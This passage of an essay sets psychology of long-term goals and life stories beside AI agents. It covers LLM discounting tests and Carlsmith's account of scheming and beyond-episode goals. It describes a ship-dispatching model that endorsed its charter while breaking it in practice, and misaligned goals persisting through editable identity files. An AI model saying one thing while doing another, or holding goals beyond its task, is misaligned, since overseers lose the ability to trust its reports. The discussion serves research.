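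Once she has settled what to do on Thursday, she still has to decide details such as which library to use and when to eat. Her intention also rules out some options. When a friend suggests a film that night, she notices that she is busy, without comparing the film with a career in medicine. Bratman thinks creatures like us need such plans because we have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with our later selves. She should still abandon the plan if something serious happens, such as her mother being taken to hospital. But if she reopens the question whenever something tempting comes up, she will be deciding when the hyperbolic curve most favours temptation.

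Planning can also make goals fit together. Most people want incompatible things every day, and there is nothing wrong with the student wanting both to go out and to stay in on Thursday. But if she intends to do both, she has made a mistake and has to drop one. Desires can conflict for a lifetime, but anyone who turns some of them into plans must choose a set they can carry out. The student's plans for the term may be orderly even if she remains just as tired and just as fond of the bar.

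Bratman's argument is philosophical, but psychologists have tested a simple kind of plan, which Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. It has the form "if this happens, I will do that". The student might decide, "If it is six o'clock on Thursday, I will walk to the library." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that people who made such plans did about two-thirds of a standard deviation better at reaching their goals, a fairly large effect in psychology.

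The benefit seems smaller when the difficulty is temptation. In *Do Implementation Intentions Help to Eat a Healthy Diet?*, a review of diet studies, Adriaanse and colleagues (2011) found that if-then plans increased healthy eating by about half a standard deviation but reduced unhealthy eating by only 0.29. Remembering to buy apples mostly means noticing the right moment, while refusing crisps means overriding a craving. If-then plans may therefore get the student to the library on a free evening more reliably than they get her out of the bar. They also don't give her a goal, since she has to want to pass chemistry before she can plan for it.

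### Waiting for the second marshmallow

In Walter Mischel's marshmallow test, an experimenter leaves a young child with a treat and promises a second if the child waits. Follow-up studies of Mischel's participants found that those who had waited longer at around age four did better at school as teenagers, and many people concluded that early willpower affects how a person's life turns out.

In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) studied a larger and more varied group of American children, focusing on those whose mothers had not finished college. Children who waited longer at age four still tended to have higher achievement at fifteen, but the link was half as strong as in the earlier work. It shrank by another two-thirds when they accounted for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Most of the remaining link depended on whether a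 child could wait at least twenty seconds. Waiting longer had little connection with behaviour at fifteen.

So the test probably measures much more than willpower. A child who has learned that promised treats often don't arrive is sensible to eat the first one. The results also give little support to the idea that people keep long-term goals because they were born patient. What they learn later could matter more, including the planning habits that Ainslie and Bratman describe.

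People can also be patient without planning in any rich sense. A brain injury left K.C. unable to remember events from his own life or imagine future ones. Kwan and colleagues (2012), in *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel*, asked him to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. He discounted the later sums as steeply and consistently as healthy people do, although he couldn't picture what he would do with the money or explain why he chose to wait.

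K.C. is only one patient, but his case is enough to show that a person can make normal choices about delayed money without imagining themselves receiving it. He might still have been unable to pursue a career for ten years, because he would not have remembered deciding on it. A language model could have a similar gap, since it can answer questions about money ten years away without having any plans for next week.

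### What an AI agent plans for

When developers ask a coding agent to fix a bug, it has to read the report, find the right file, change it and run the tests, in roughly that order. A plan helps it keep track of which steps depend on which. The student needs this kind of planning too, because medical schools require chemistry. But she also needs plans to overrule drives that will come back on Thursday whatever she decides on Sunday, and it is unclear whether an agent has drives like these.

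The best candidate for a competing desire in an AI agent is the pull of a shortcut, such as a published fix it could copy. Copying the fix looks like giving in to temptation, but the shortcut may only trigger a trained habit. Nothing has to build up in the agent between tasks the way tiredness builds up in a student.

Researchers could use hyperbolic discounting to tell the difference. They could ask an agent at the start of a job whether it would copy a published fix, then let it come across one near the end. An agent that refuses in advance, when refusing has consequences for the job, but reliably copies the fix when it appears would show something like the student's reversal. An agent like the one Baines and colleagues trained to assign ships, which endorsed its charter in conversation and broke it in practice, would probably show a gap between what it says and what it does at any stage.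 Drift from an assigned goal is ambiguous in a related way, because the agent may simply have lost track of the goal.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates several causes that these tests could confuse. A model may consider later consequences but give them less weight (discounting), or it may fail to consider them at all (limited planning). It may also tend to repeat its previous action, or occasionally choose without regard to what the options are worth. The student's problem on Thursday is discounting, since she knows about the exam. If an agent takes a shortcut because it never considered what happens when the software is in use, it needs to look further ahead, and a bargain with its later self wouldn't help.

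AI agents working on long tasks often keep a plan in a file and reread it as they go. This helps them remember what they decided, but it doesn't give them a reason to stick to it.

### Asking models whether they would wait

Researchers have tested language models with economists' questions about money and delay. *LLM economicus?* (2024), an early test, used sums up to $1,000 and delays from a month to fifty years, and found that every model discounted the future more steeply than people do. More recent tests mostly find that models discount it less steeply. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end of the range.

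The most careful of these tests is in *EconEvals* (2025). Researchers told 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question twenty times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and worked out the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates for four of the models were:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
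|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5's discount rate is nearly the same at every delay, as an exponential discounter's would be. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate is highest at the shortest delay, as a hyperbolic discounter's would be. But Gemini's pattern could also arise because waiting for any payment is a nuisance, which matters more when the gain is small. In one trial the model turned down $105 in a month for $100 now, and its explanation mentioned both the effort of keeping track of a future payment and the risk of never receiving it.

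All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the oldest, made fairly consistent choices, and newer models tended to be more consistent. Adding a name for the user, such as one typical of a white woman or a black man, made little difference. When the researchers specified an interest rate for the user, the models' choices followed it well. An appetite is very different, because telling the student to be less tired doesn't change how tired she is. A model's patience in this test seems to be a default that applies when nobody has said what the user wants.

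*Utility Engineering* (2025) draws a more striking conclusion from similar evidence. It had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, and a hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. The fit improved as models got larger, which the paper takes as a sign that these models place considerable weight on the future. That conclusion goes too far, because the shape of a curve doesn't determine how steep it is. The student in the example has a perfectly hyperbolic curve and very little patience. The analysis also left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. And a model trained on human writing could reproduce a human pattern of choices without having the urges that make it a problem for people.

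Other tests find models' choices much less consistent. Anyone who discounts future money sensibly should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow this pattern, nor did those of several models that reason before answering. *Artificial Finance* found that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and two other models gave answers implying that they would rather have the same money later than sooner, which makes no economic sense.

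Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire and found that models discounted future money three to eight times less steeply than people. The human discount rate, k, was about 0.013 per day, so $100 in a month would be worth about $72 now. For a model with a k of 0.004, it would be worth about $89. Written reasoning made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

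They then asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with the result to be judged after one to five years, so only the first option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended on which option was listed first. Of 30 models, only leading ones, such as the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models did so with a rule of thumb that failed at longer deadlines. Respecting a deadline is one of the most basic parts of planning, so the weaker models' stated patience can't amount to much of a plan.

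Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted the small model's preference between the near and distant future by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. At the most effective setting, this raised the odds of the long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. Developers may eventually be able to set how far ahead a model looks, though the method has so far worked on one small model, and the model's writing got worse when the researchers pushed it further.

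*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) reproduces the marshmallow test more closely by tracking, minute by minute, whether a model goes on waiting. But a child gets hungrier and more bored while waiting, whereas the model's minutes pass only in text. Even good results would show that a model behaved patiently, but not that it had overruled a competing desire to do so.

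### How far ahead does training make an agent care?

The worry about lasting goals is about the consequences agents act to bring about, which may have little to do with their answers about money. Training might limit how distant those consequences can be. Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes, such as single attempts at a coding task, and strengthens whatever led to reward within each one. If an agent spent part of each attempt preparing for some advantage next month, the preparation would earn no reward and would take effort away from the task, so training should weaken the habit. Over many episodes, this favours agents whose goals don't extend beyond the current task.

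*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a language model's episode usually ends when the model produces a marker that completes its response. The model's own behaviour therefore determines how long the episode lasts. Developers often penalize responses that run past a set length, but this limits only how much the model writes, and a short response can have consequences that last for years. The time span that matters is how far into the future events can affect the reward.

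Agents trained in short episodes can learn to act for a much longer future. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes simulated robots that learned to hop and walk in episodes of at most 300 time steps. A standard algorithm counted no reward after the cut-off. An alternative version estimated how much reward would have followed and gave the robot credit for it. Robots trained this way did much better in tests that could run for a million steps. Developers usually score a language model's finished response, so they have less use for such estimates.

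An agent's goals could also outlast its episodes without any such estimate. A coding agent may learn to want passing tests in general, rather than only until the current task ends, because its training never included a case where the difference mattered. If the broader goal doesn't reduce reward, training won't tend to remove it. Similarly, a student can learn to like chemistry in a course that ends in June and still like it in September.

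Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls goals of this kind beyond-episode goals and proposes experiments to study them. To tell whether a goal goes beyond the episode, researchers would first have to establish how long the episode is, meaning how far ahead training pushes a model to look. They could then train a model on short tasks and see whether it gives up reward now for gains later. They could also try to train that tendency away by offering the model such trades and rewarding it for declining them. Carlsmith suggests doing this with models that don't yet understand that they are in training, because a model that did could decline only to appear well behaved.

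## Does a life story steer a person, and does a model have one?

A plan can carry the student through a term, but becoming a doctor takes most of a decade. In that time she may move to another city, fail an exam and lose interest for a few months. Many psychologists think a life story helps people stay committed through such changes. If she thinks of herself as someone who has been heading for medicine since a childhood stay in hospital, she sees a failed exam as a setback rather than a reason to stop.

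People learn to tell life stories mostly in their teens, and researchers can rate how well the stories hang together. It is much less certain that the stories steer anyone. Most of the evidence is about how people feel, and little of it shows whether a good story improves a person's life or the other way around. A language model presents a character to its users, but without a stored record it has no memory of its own past. Its description of itself also may not match how it acts.

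### From a parent's questions to a whole life

Children first learn to tell stories about single events, largely by talking with their parents. After a trip to the zoo, one father might ask his daughter only whether she had fun, while another might ask why the gorilla scared her and what made her feel better. McAdams and McLean (2013), in *Narrative Identity*, report that parents who talk about causes and feelings tend to have children who are better at telling stories about themselves. Some of this research is experimental, so the link probably isn't explained only by talkative parents having talkative children.

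By the early school years, most children can give a clear account of a single event, but few can yet tell the story of their lives. When Annette Bohn and Dorthe Berntsen asked children to write their life stories, 28% of the ten-year-olds wrote about only one event. Twelve-year-olds connected several events, and most fourteen-year-olds wrote detailed, coherent stories. Habermas and Reese (2015) add in *Getting a life takes time* that children who told single events well for their age were no better than others at telling a whole life.

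In 2000 Tilmann Habermas and Susan Bluck proposed that people can't build a life story before adolescence because they lack both the mental abilities and the motive. Teenagers become better at thinking about themselves abstractly and at handling contradictions, and other people start to expect them to know who they are.

Habermas and Reese quote Dorian, a 20-year-old who wanted to be a carpenter, as an example of the new ability. As a young adolescent he had spent four years in the Amazon region with his parents. It was the happiest time of his life, and he felt indebted to the people who had welcomed him. He reasoned that a carpenter could be useful there. A nine-year-old boy could describe the Amazon and say that he wanted to be a carpenter, but he would probably not give his time there as the reason.

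Listeners continue to shape these stories. McAdams and McLean describe experiments in which people told more personally elaborated stories to attentive listeners than to distracted ones. In another study, people were more likely to keep their interpretation of a memory if their romantic partner agreed with it. Looking for meaning in the past isn't always good for people, though. Among boys in early adolescence, those who did more of it tended to have lower well-being, a pattern that seems to disappear or reverse by late adolescence.

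### Rating a life out of seven

Researchers in this tradition record people telling their lives and rate the transcripts for three kinds of coherence. Temporal coherence is how easily a listener can tell when things happened. Causal coherence (its full name is causal-motivational) is how well the story explains the way events and motives made the narrator who they are. Thematic coherence is how well it connects different episodes through something they share. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas (2018), in *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey*, give the wording of the seven-point scales, which in simplified form runs:

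| | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The listener can never tell when or in what order things happened | The listener can tell some of the time | The order and timing are always clear |
| Causal | The narrator's personality does not develop, or changes only superficially | Events support a change in personality, but the narrator doesn't elaborate on it | Turning points and motives make the development clear |
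| Thematic | Episodes have no visible connection | Episodes clearly have something in common, but the narrator doesn't name it | The narrator connects varied episodes in a logical way |

The aspiring doctor would score well for causal coherence if she explained how her hospital stay changed what she wanted, and for thematic coherence if she connected that stay, her care-home job and her habit of looking after younger cousins.

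These scales rate how a text comes across to a listener, so a skilled liar could score seven on all three. They don't test whether the hospital stay influenced her, and they don't measure choice consistency, goal fit or persistence.

Thematic coherence comes closest to persistence, because it stresses what has stayed the same. Robert, aged 73, told Habermas's team that his whole life had been a rebellion against the Nazi ideology his parents tried to instil in him, and that this had led him to fight against racism and authoritarianism. Rebellion may have guided him for sixty years, or he may have noticed the theme when he looked back and left out the years it didn't fit.

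### Telling one's life every four years

Köber, Schmiedek and Habermas (2015), in *Characterizing lifespan development of three aspects of coherence in life narratives*, followed people over eight years to see when each kind of coherence appears. They began in Germany in 2003 with 114 people aged 8, 12, 16 and 20. Four years later they added 58 adults aged about 40 and 65. Participants wrote their seven most important memories on cards, put them in order, and then spent about fifteen minutes explaining, without interruption, how they had become the person they were. Most came back every four years until 2011, giving 531 life stories.

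The children's stories lacked most kinds of coherence. Temporal and causal coherence rose substantially through adolescence and into early adulthood. Thematic coherence also rose, and it kept rising through middle adulthood.

Köber and colleagues followed the same people over time, so their results for the teenage years are stronger than a comparison of different age groups would be. The adults who joined in 2007 told their lives only twice, four years apart, so the finding about middle adulthood relies more on comparing generations. Practice may also have helped the younger participants, who told their lives up to four times. Most participants were well educated, and 71% had the highest German school qualification or were about to get it.

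Most eleven-year-olds can't yet tell a coherent life story, but their choices on the snack test are already about as consistent as adults'. So a life story isn't what makes simple choices consistent. If it affects people's goals at all, it probably affects the long-term ones.

### Stories from Karabük, Istanbul and Frankfurt

A life story may matter more in some societies than in others. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas compared four groups of 24 students: those from the countryside around Karabük, a provincial Turkish city; those born in Istanbul; those in Frankfurt whose families came from Turkey; and those in Frankfurt with German parents. All three kinds of coherence tended to rise across the groups in that order.

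They also asked each student to name the seven events most likely to happen in an ordinary person's life, and measured how closely the answer matched the life script shared by the student's group. Students with more conventional answers tended to tell less coherent stories, with correlations of −.37 for temporal, −.45 for causal and −.35 for thematic coherence. Conventionality accounted for much, but not all, of the difference between groups in causal and thematic coherence.

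Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas conclude that people need a coherent life story more where society expects them to make their own way. A person has less to explain if everyone around her already knows what comes next in her life. Of the students with German parents, 42% listed leaving home among their most important memories, and nobody in the other groups did. Most of the Karabük students did mention leaving home, but only when telling their life stories. They described it as very painful, and most wanted to go back after graduating.

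The size of these differences is uncertain, partly because one of the two raters knew the study's hypothesis and both could tell which group a speaker belonged to. The German group's parents had also spent about six years longer in education than the Karabük parents.

The Karabük students still give us reason not to read a low score as a sign of wavering goals. A student who plans to return home and live near her parents may keep that goal for life without needing a turning point to explain it.

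### Does a better story lead to a better life?

McAdams and McLean report that middle-aged adults with a strong commitment to future generations often tell stories in which something bad leads to something good, such as a father's death that brings a family closer. People whose stories resolve painful events positively tend to be happier.

A cheerful person might both feel well and tell hopeful stories, so researchers ask whether stories predict well-being after allowing for personality traits. Jonathan Adler and colleagues concluded in a 2016 review that they generally do. So the stories are more than an indirect measure of cheerfulness, but something else could still cause both the stories and the well-being.

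Few studies say much about the direction of cause. McAdams and McLean single out two:

- Royette Tavernier and Teena Willoughby studied students in their last year of high school. Those who found positive meaning in a difficult turning point had higher well-being than those who didn't, even after the researchers allowed for their well-being three years earlier.
- Adler asked psychotherapy patients to write briefly about their treatment before each of at least twelve sessions. As treatment went on, patients described themselves as more in control of their lives, and this change came before their mental health improved.

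Adler's result is more persuasive because the patients' stories changed before their questionnaire scores improved, but that order doesn't prove the stories caused the improvement. A patient who has started sleeping better may feel more in control, and write that way, some weeks before a questionnaire picks up the change. The therapist may also have caused both changes. McAdams and McLean say the field needs more long-term studies and controlled experiments.

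The benefit also seems to depend on circumstances. Camia and Zafar (2021), in *Autobiographical Meaning Making Protects the Sense of Self-Continuity Past Forced Migration*, interviewed 31 refugees in Germany, 30 of them men. Those who did more to connect events in their lives with who they were tended to feel more like the person they had been before they fled, and to be less distressed. The pattern reversed among refugees whose lives had stayed disrupted after they arrived, for example by illness, bereavement or repeated moves. Perhaps people can make sense of a loss only once it is over. Or perhaps those in the worst situations think about the past more because they are suffering.

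The ability to tell a coherent life story may depend on abilities that also help people organise their lives. Allé, Potheegadoo and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired coherence of life narratives of patients with schizophrenia*, compared 27 patients with 26 other people of similar age, schooling and IQ. The patients knew the usual life script as well as the others did, but they were worse at explaining how events had shaped them and at connecting events by theme. Among the patients, those who were better at switching between tasks told more coherent stories, with a correlation of .40. Being able to keep several things in mind and move between them may help someone both tell her life story and organise her life, even if telling the story has no effect on how she lives.

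Almost all of these studies measure well-being, distress or a sense of being the same person, and none measures how many people kept a goal. The nearest evidence is Fournier and colleagues' midlife study, which found no measurable relationship between the coherence of people's stories and how well their goals fitted together. A direct test would be to ask randomly chosen first-year medical students to work out a story that connects their past with medicine, then check years later whether they were more likely than their classmates to have become doctors.

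### People who do without a story

The philosopher Galen Strawson denies that everyone does, or should, experience life as a story. He says he has little sense of his own life as a narrative. He knows he is the same human being who did the things he remembers, but he doesn't feel that his present self was there when they happened. He argues that people like this can live well, and that their past can shape them without their telling it as a story, much as a musician's years of practice affect her playing when she isn't thinking about them.

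Strawson argues mainly from his own experience and his reading of other writers, but his case holds even if only some people are like him. A life story would then be at most one way of living a good life.

Research on memory loss suggests the same thing. Tippett, Prebble and Addis (2018), in *The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, interviewed 15 people with probable Alzheimer's disease, 15 with milder memory problems, and a healthy comparison group. The people with Alzheimer's told less orderly life stories, with fewer connections between events and the self, yet they believed as firmly as the healthy group that they were still the same person. One participant, asked to explain this, could only report feeling the same.

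The patients with the strongest belief in a lasting core self gave the least sophisticated explanations of it. Tippett and colleagues suggest that people who can explore their past in detail may also see more of what has changed, and so be less sure that they have such a self. The patients' stories still followed the usual life script in outline, so a bare story may be enough for someone to feel like the same person. K.C. could not remember his own past but made normal choices between money now and more money later. Like him, these patients show that some things people credit to the life story can survive without much of one. They don't show that someone with so little of a life story could pursue a long-term goal, such as training as a doctor.

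### Explaining a choice that never happened

A life story includes a person's reasons for their choices, and people can be wrong about those reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had.

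They hadn't chosen that face, so their explanations can't have described why they chose it. They must have come up with the reasons on the spot, and they seem to have believed them. The student could do the same with her career. Her stay in hospital may be the true reason she chose medicine, or she may have drifted into it because her friends were applying and come up with the hospital stay as a reason later, when an interviewer asked.

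Still, choosing between two strangers' faces takes a few seconds and matters little. Nobody could persuade the student that she had enrolled in law. The experiment shows that a sincere, confident explanation can be wrong, but not that most explanations are.

Even a false story about the past could affect what a person does next. On Ainslie's account of self-control, the student looks at her record when she decides whether her rule about Thursdays is worth keeping. If she wrongly believes she has always wanted to be a doctor, giving up will seem like a bigger break with that record than it is. Her family, who have heard the story many times, will probably think so too. The story could then help her persist even though it is false. This is a reasonable conjecture, but these studies don't test it.

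### A character without a past

A language model's persona is the character it presents, with its typical values and manner. A commercial chatbot, for example, usually presents itself as an AI assistant and answers a question about a leaking tap patiently and politely. The underlying model learned in pretraining to write in the voices of many other characters, including rude ones. In later training, developers give it a default character by showing it examples of the assistant's replies and rewarding replies that fit that character.

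On one account, known as persona selection, this later training makes the model favour one of the many characters it can already write, and then refines that character. If the account is right, training on a narrow subject can have broad effects, because each example is also evidence of what kind of character the model is supposed to be. The cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* fits this account, since training a model on a few preferences about cheese, together with documents explaining them, affected what it favoured on other subjects.

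The ship experiment by Baines and colleagues fits less well. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, which it should have stopped doing if the contrary examples had simply switched it to a profit-minded character.

The default character can also change when users ask for a different one, and pressure in a conversation may change it without anyone asking. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, describes a model that correctly states that vaccines don't cause autism. A few turns later, it replies that there are debates, although nothing new has come up except the user's insistence that they do. Natangelo uses the exchange as an illustration and doesn't measure how often this happens.

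A life story explains how someone came to be the way they are, which even a perfectly stable persona would not do. A model does have a history, because training changed its weights millions of times, but it doesn't remember the training as a series of events. It is a little like an adult who speaks French and has no memory of the lessons. If such a model says that it learned honesty through hard experience, the sentence is plausible but not based on any record of its past.

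### Does a self-description change what a model does?

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, built a benchmark that separates what an agent can say about itself from what it does. They wrote sixteen identities, each with a name, a mission, a ranking of values, a way of addressing its human collaborator and a "parent", meaning the identity that came before it. They installed each identity in agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6, giving 48 combinations. Every conversation started afresh, and the agent reloaded its identity from a file.

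The agents had basic facts about their identity available but mostly left them out when they described themselves. All 48 gave their parent's name when asked for it directly. When asked to say in four natural sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator, only one named its parent. Fourteen gave their own name, and 39 used a label belonging to the software they ran on.

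Wording explains part of this. "Where do you come from?" need not mean "name your parent", and naming the developer of an ordinary chatbot might be a sensible answer. When Zhao and Zhao gave eight of the identities explicit cues about what to include in a follow-up, the number of answers containing all three identifiers they were looking for rose from none to seven. People also leave things out depending on how someone asks, so the omissions are weak evidence that the agents lacked a sense of who they were. The follow-up does show that a single self-description is a poor guide to what a model knows about itself.

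To test conduct, the benchmark gives two agents identities with opposite values and has them face the same decision, so the right choice for one is wrong for the other. An agent that ignores its identity and does whatever seems sensible can't get both right. In early trials, models scored 11.3% on the benchmark without any description of their identity and 94.0% when the description was repeated to them. The description clearly helped, but the benchmark covers recall as well as decisions, so these totals don't show how much it changed what the models chose to do.

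The scores also depend on the grader. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra graded the same set of answers, Claude gave an average score 12.5 percentage points lower.

A self-description can probably affect what a model does if the description is in the model's context during the task and nothing conflicts with it. When training conflicts with it, as in the ship experiment, the self-description may be no better a guide to the model's choices than the explanations in the face experiment were to people's choices.

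### Two Maras and one profile

The effect of leaving out a model's past is clearest when two different pasts lead to the same present. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two software engineers called Mara, both 30 and from Montana, with the same education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. Suppose an agent playing Mara has only the shared profile, and someone asks where she found the best matcha in Kyoto. A model trained on a lot of text about Kyoto can easily invent a tea shop, but that answer would be false for the Seattle Mara, who has never been there.

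He and Yu prove a limit on how well such an agent can do on questions where the two lives require different answers. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it answers in the same way for both. If it is right for the Kyoto Mara 70% of the time, it can be right for the Seattle Mara at most 30% of the time, so its average can't exceed 50%. If *m* lives share one profile, the limit is 1/*m*. A better model wouldn't help, because the profile doesn't contain the information needed to tell the lives apart.

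In a small pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agents that had only the profile scored 0% at telling the lives apart, while agents with access to the recorded history scored between 87.5% and 100%. The pilot used just two pairs of lives, so the exact figures mean little, but the proof predicts such a gap.

The Maras also need to know what they haven't done. A person rarely has trouble with this because she has lived only one life, but a model has read about thousands of lives and can produce a convincing memory from any of them.

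Natangelo proposes a broader test of whether a system remains the same partner in conversation over time. It has five conditions:

- memory: if a user mentions a food allergy, the system takes it into account when planning meals several conversations later;
- goals: it keeps to aims such as accuracy when the user would prefer agreement;
- self-correction: it notices its mistakes, and a correction still holds later on;
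- views and style: it doesn't change its position or manner without a reason, and says so when it does;
- role: it remains the character it claims to be and keeps to the limits of that role.

He argues that current systems don't meet these conditions because of how they work. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it has to send the conversation again each time, and older parts drop out when the text gets too long. He thinks larger models and longer inputs won't fix this.

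The argument consists of a framework and examples, without scores to support it. It is strongest on memory, where the cause is plain, and weaker on views and goals. For example, a model's tendency to tell the truth about vaccines is in its weights, which don't reset between conversations. If the model changes its answer under pressure from a user, forgetting is not the obvious explanation, because its earlier statement may still be in its input.

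### Continuity from a file

Developers often supply the missing past from saved notes, which the software adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. Natangelo calls this retrieval and not retention, because the notes never become part of the model. But when Zhao and Zhao's agents were asked directly for facts about themselves, they found every one in such a file, and people rely on diaries and photographs too. Notes help only if the software retrieves them when they are needed, so a saved allergy is no use if the software misses it when the user asks for a recipe.

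Sun, Hong and Zhang (2025) go further in *Sophia* and try to give an agent a narrative identity. Their prototype keeps a linked record of its goals, experiences and self-assessments, along with a model of its own abilities and its basic creed. It uses these to set itself new goals, with built-in rewards for things like curiosity and self-consistency. In a 24-hour run in a simulated web environment, they report that it needed 80% fewer reasoning steps for tasks it had met before and succeeded 40% more often at the hardest tasks. Those gains could come from reusing stored solutions rather than from the narrative. The evidence that the agent had a coherent identity is the researchers' own qualitative judgement of that one run.

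An agent's stored identity also differs from a person's in who can change it. The student's family can dispute her story but can't replace it overnight, whereas an agent's file can be replaced by anyone with access to it, including the agent if it has permission to edit. Zhao and Zhao therefore test whether an agent accepts an authorised change to its identity and refuses the same change from an ordinary user. If a misaligned goal got into the file, the agent would read it at the start of every session, so the goal could persist for months without any further training.

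## Could training alone turn scattered habits into broad goals?

Further training might combine an agent's separate habits, such as copying fixes and flattering users, into one broad, misaligned goal. That goal could then last for months in the agent's identity file.

Two theories describe how this might happen, and their proponents apply them to people as well as AI. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think reward builds up many separate influences on behaviour, which then have to be reconciled somehow. Richard Ngo thinks a mind may replace several values with a single simpler, broader one. Neither theory has much direct evidence. Experiments show that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects, but most of them suggest that the model is taking on a character it learned from pretraining text rather than building a new goal out of its habits.

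### A baby and a juice pouch

Pope and Turner set out their account, shard theory, in 2022. The introduction to Pope's 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP described the theory as a perspective that focuses on the similarities between AI training and a person's learning over a lifetime.

Their example is a baby who likes juice. One day he happens to grab a juice pouch in front of him, and the taste sets off the reward system in his brain. This strengthens whatever his brain was doing just beforehand, so he is more likely to grab the next pouch he sees. Later rewards strengthen crawling around to look for a pouch, and then keeping track of where pouches might be, so that what began as a reflex comes to affect his plans.

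Pope and Turner call an influence like this a shard. It affects decisions in certain situations because it led to reward in similar ones. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, gain more influence over what the person does next time.

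The reward system can't identify which of those thoughts led to the reward. *Shard Theory*, an overview written with feedback from Pope and Turner, suggests that the system might strengthen everything new that the brain did in the previous thirty seconds or so. The baby would then pick up many proxies for juice at once. By the same reasoning, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests would pick up many proxies, each active in different situations.

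These influences often conflict, and the overview treats the more sophisticated ones as if they were negotiating. It describes someone who dislikes her egotistical streak and turns down the best law school that accepts her. The salary would help with her other goals, but she expects the school to make her more egotistical, so her other motives lead her to refuse before egotism can outweigh them. People who have never tried heroin avoid it for a similar reason. When the negotiation goes badly, a person may avoid bars for weeks and then binge when something reminds him of drink. This bargaining is between motives that exist at the same time, unlike Ainslie's, which is between the same person on different days.

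Negotiation could also produce broad goals. Suppose a boy has learned separately to tell his parents the truth, to keep his friends' secrets and to return what he borrows. A single rule, such as never betraying someone's trust, might fit all three habits in the situations where they apply. But the rule also covers employers, strangers and governments, and no experience has shaped what it implies there. According to the overview, people do roughly this when they look for a moral philosophy that agrees with their intuitions.

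Shard theory fits the fact that people behave differently in different settings, but older theories of conditioning explain that too. A larger difficulty, according to the overview, is that older people are better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without new punishment, which a crude reward system shouldn't make possible. Critics also cite twin studies suggesting that political attitudes are partly heritable, although defenders reply that genes could affect how a brain learns without specifying its opinions. The overview tentatively concludes that the theory probably won't work out, though it presents rival accounts as no better supported.

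### When one value absorbs several

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) defines systematising values as coming to see them as examples of a simpler and broader value. Ngo compares this with progress in science. Before Darwin, people knew thousands of facts about animal behaviour, and afterwards they could understand most of them as results of one process.

Ngo thinks a person choosing values balances simplicity against keeping the values she already has, which he calls conservatism, much as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data. Utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most welfare, strongly favor simplicity and endorse some conclusions that most people find hard to accept. In less extreme cases, someone upset by a polluted river, a felled wood and a whale hunt may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, or a child who likes winning games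 may grow into an adult who wants to achieve something on a large scale.

One commenter on Ngo's post asked why anybody would make such a switch. If a woman cares about her friends Alice and Bob, she may support policies that make everyone richer as a means of helping them. But that gives her no reason to stop caring about her friends in particular and start caring about everyone.

Ngo replied that people's original values are often too vague to settle hard cases. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may not know whether to tell a dying man that his son has been arrested. A broader value that explains why honesty and kindness matter would give her an answer, but it might also change what she thinks honesty requires. The commenter pointed out that people without such a value still decide after some hesitation. Both are right about some people, but the discussion offers only examples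 and no measurements of how often the switch happens.

Ngo himself thinks the human evidence is mostly confined to morality. People rarely try to derive their taste in food from a single principle, and he warns that AI systems may systematise their values much less than people do. Another reply to his post questioned his best example, hardcore utilitarians. It suggested that many people who describe themselves this way seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with the rest of them and sometimes suppresses it. If that is right, a person can adopt a simple theory of her values without her motives becoming any simpler. The ship-dispatching model showed a similar split, as it kept endorsing its charter while its choices favoured profit.

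### What an AI might systematise

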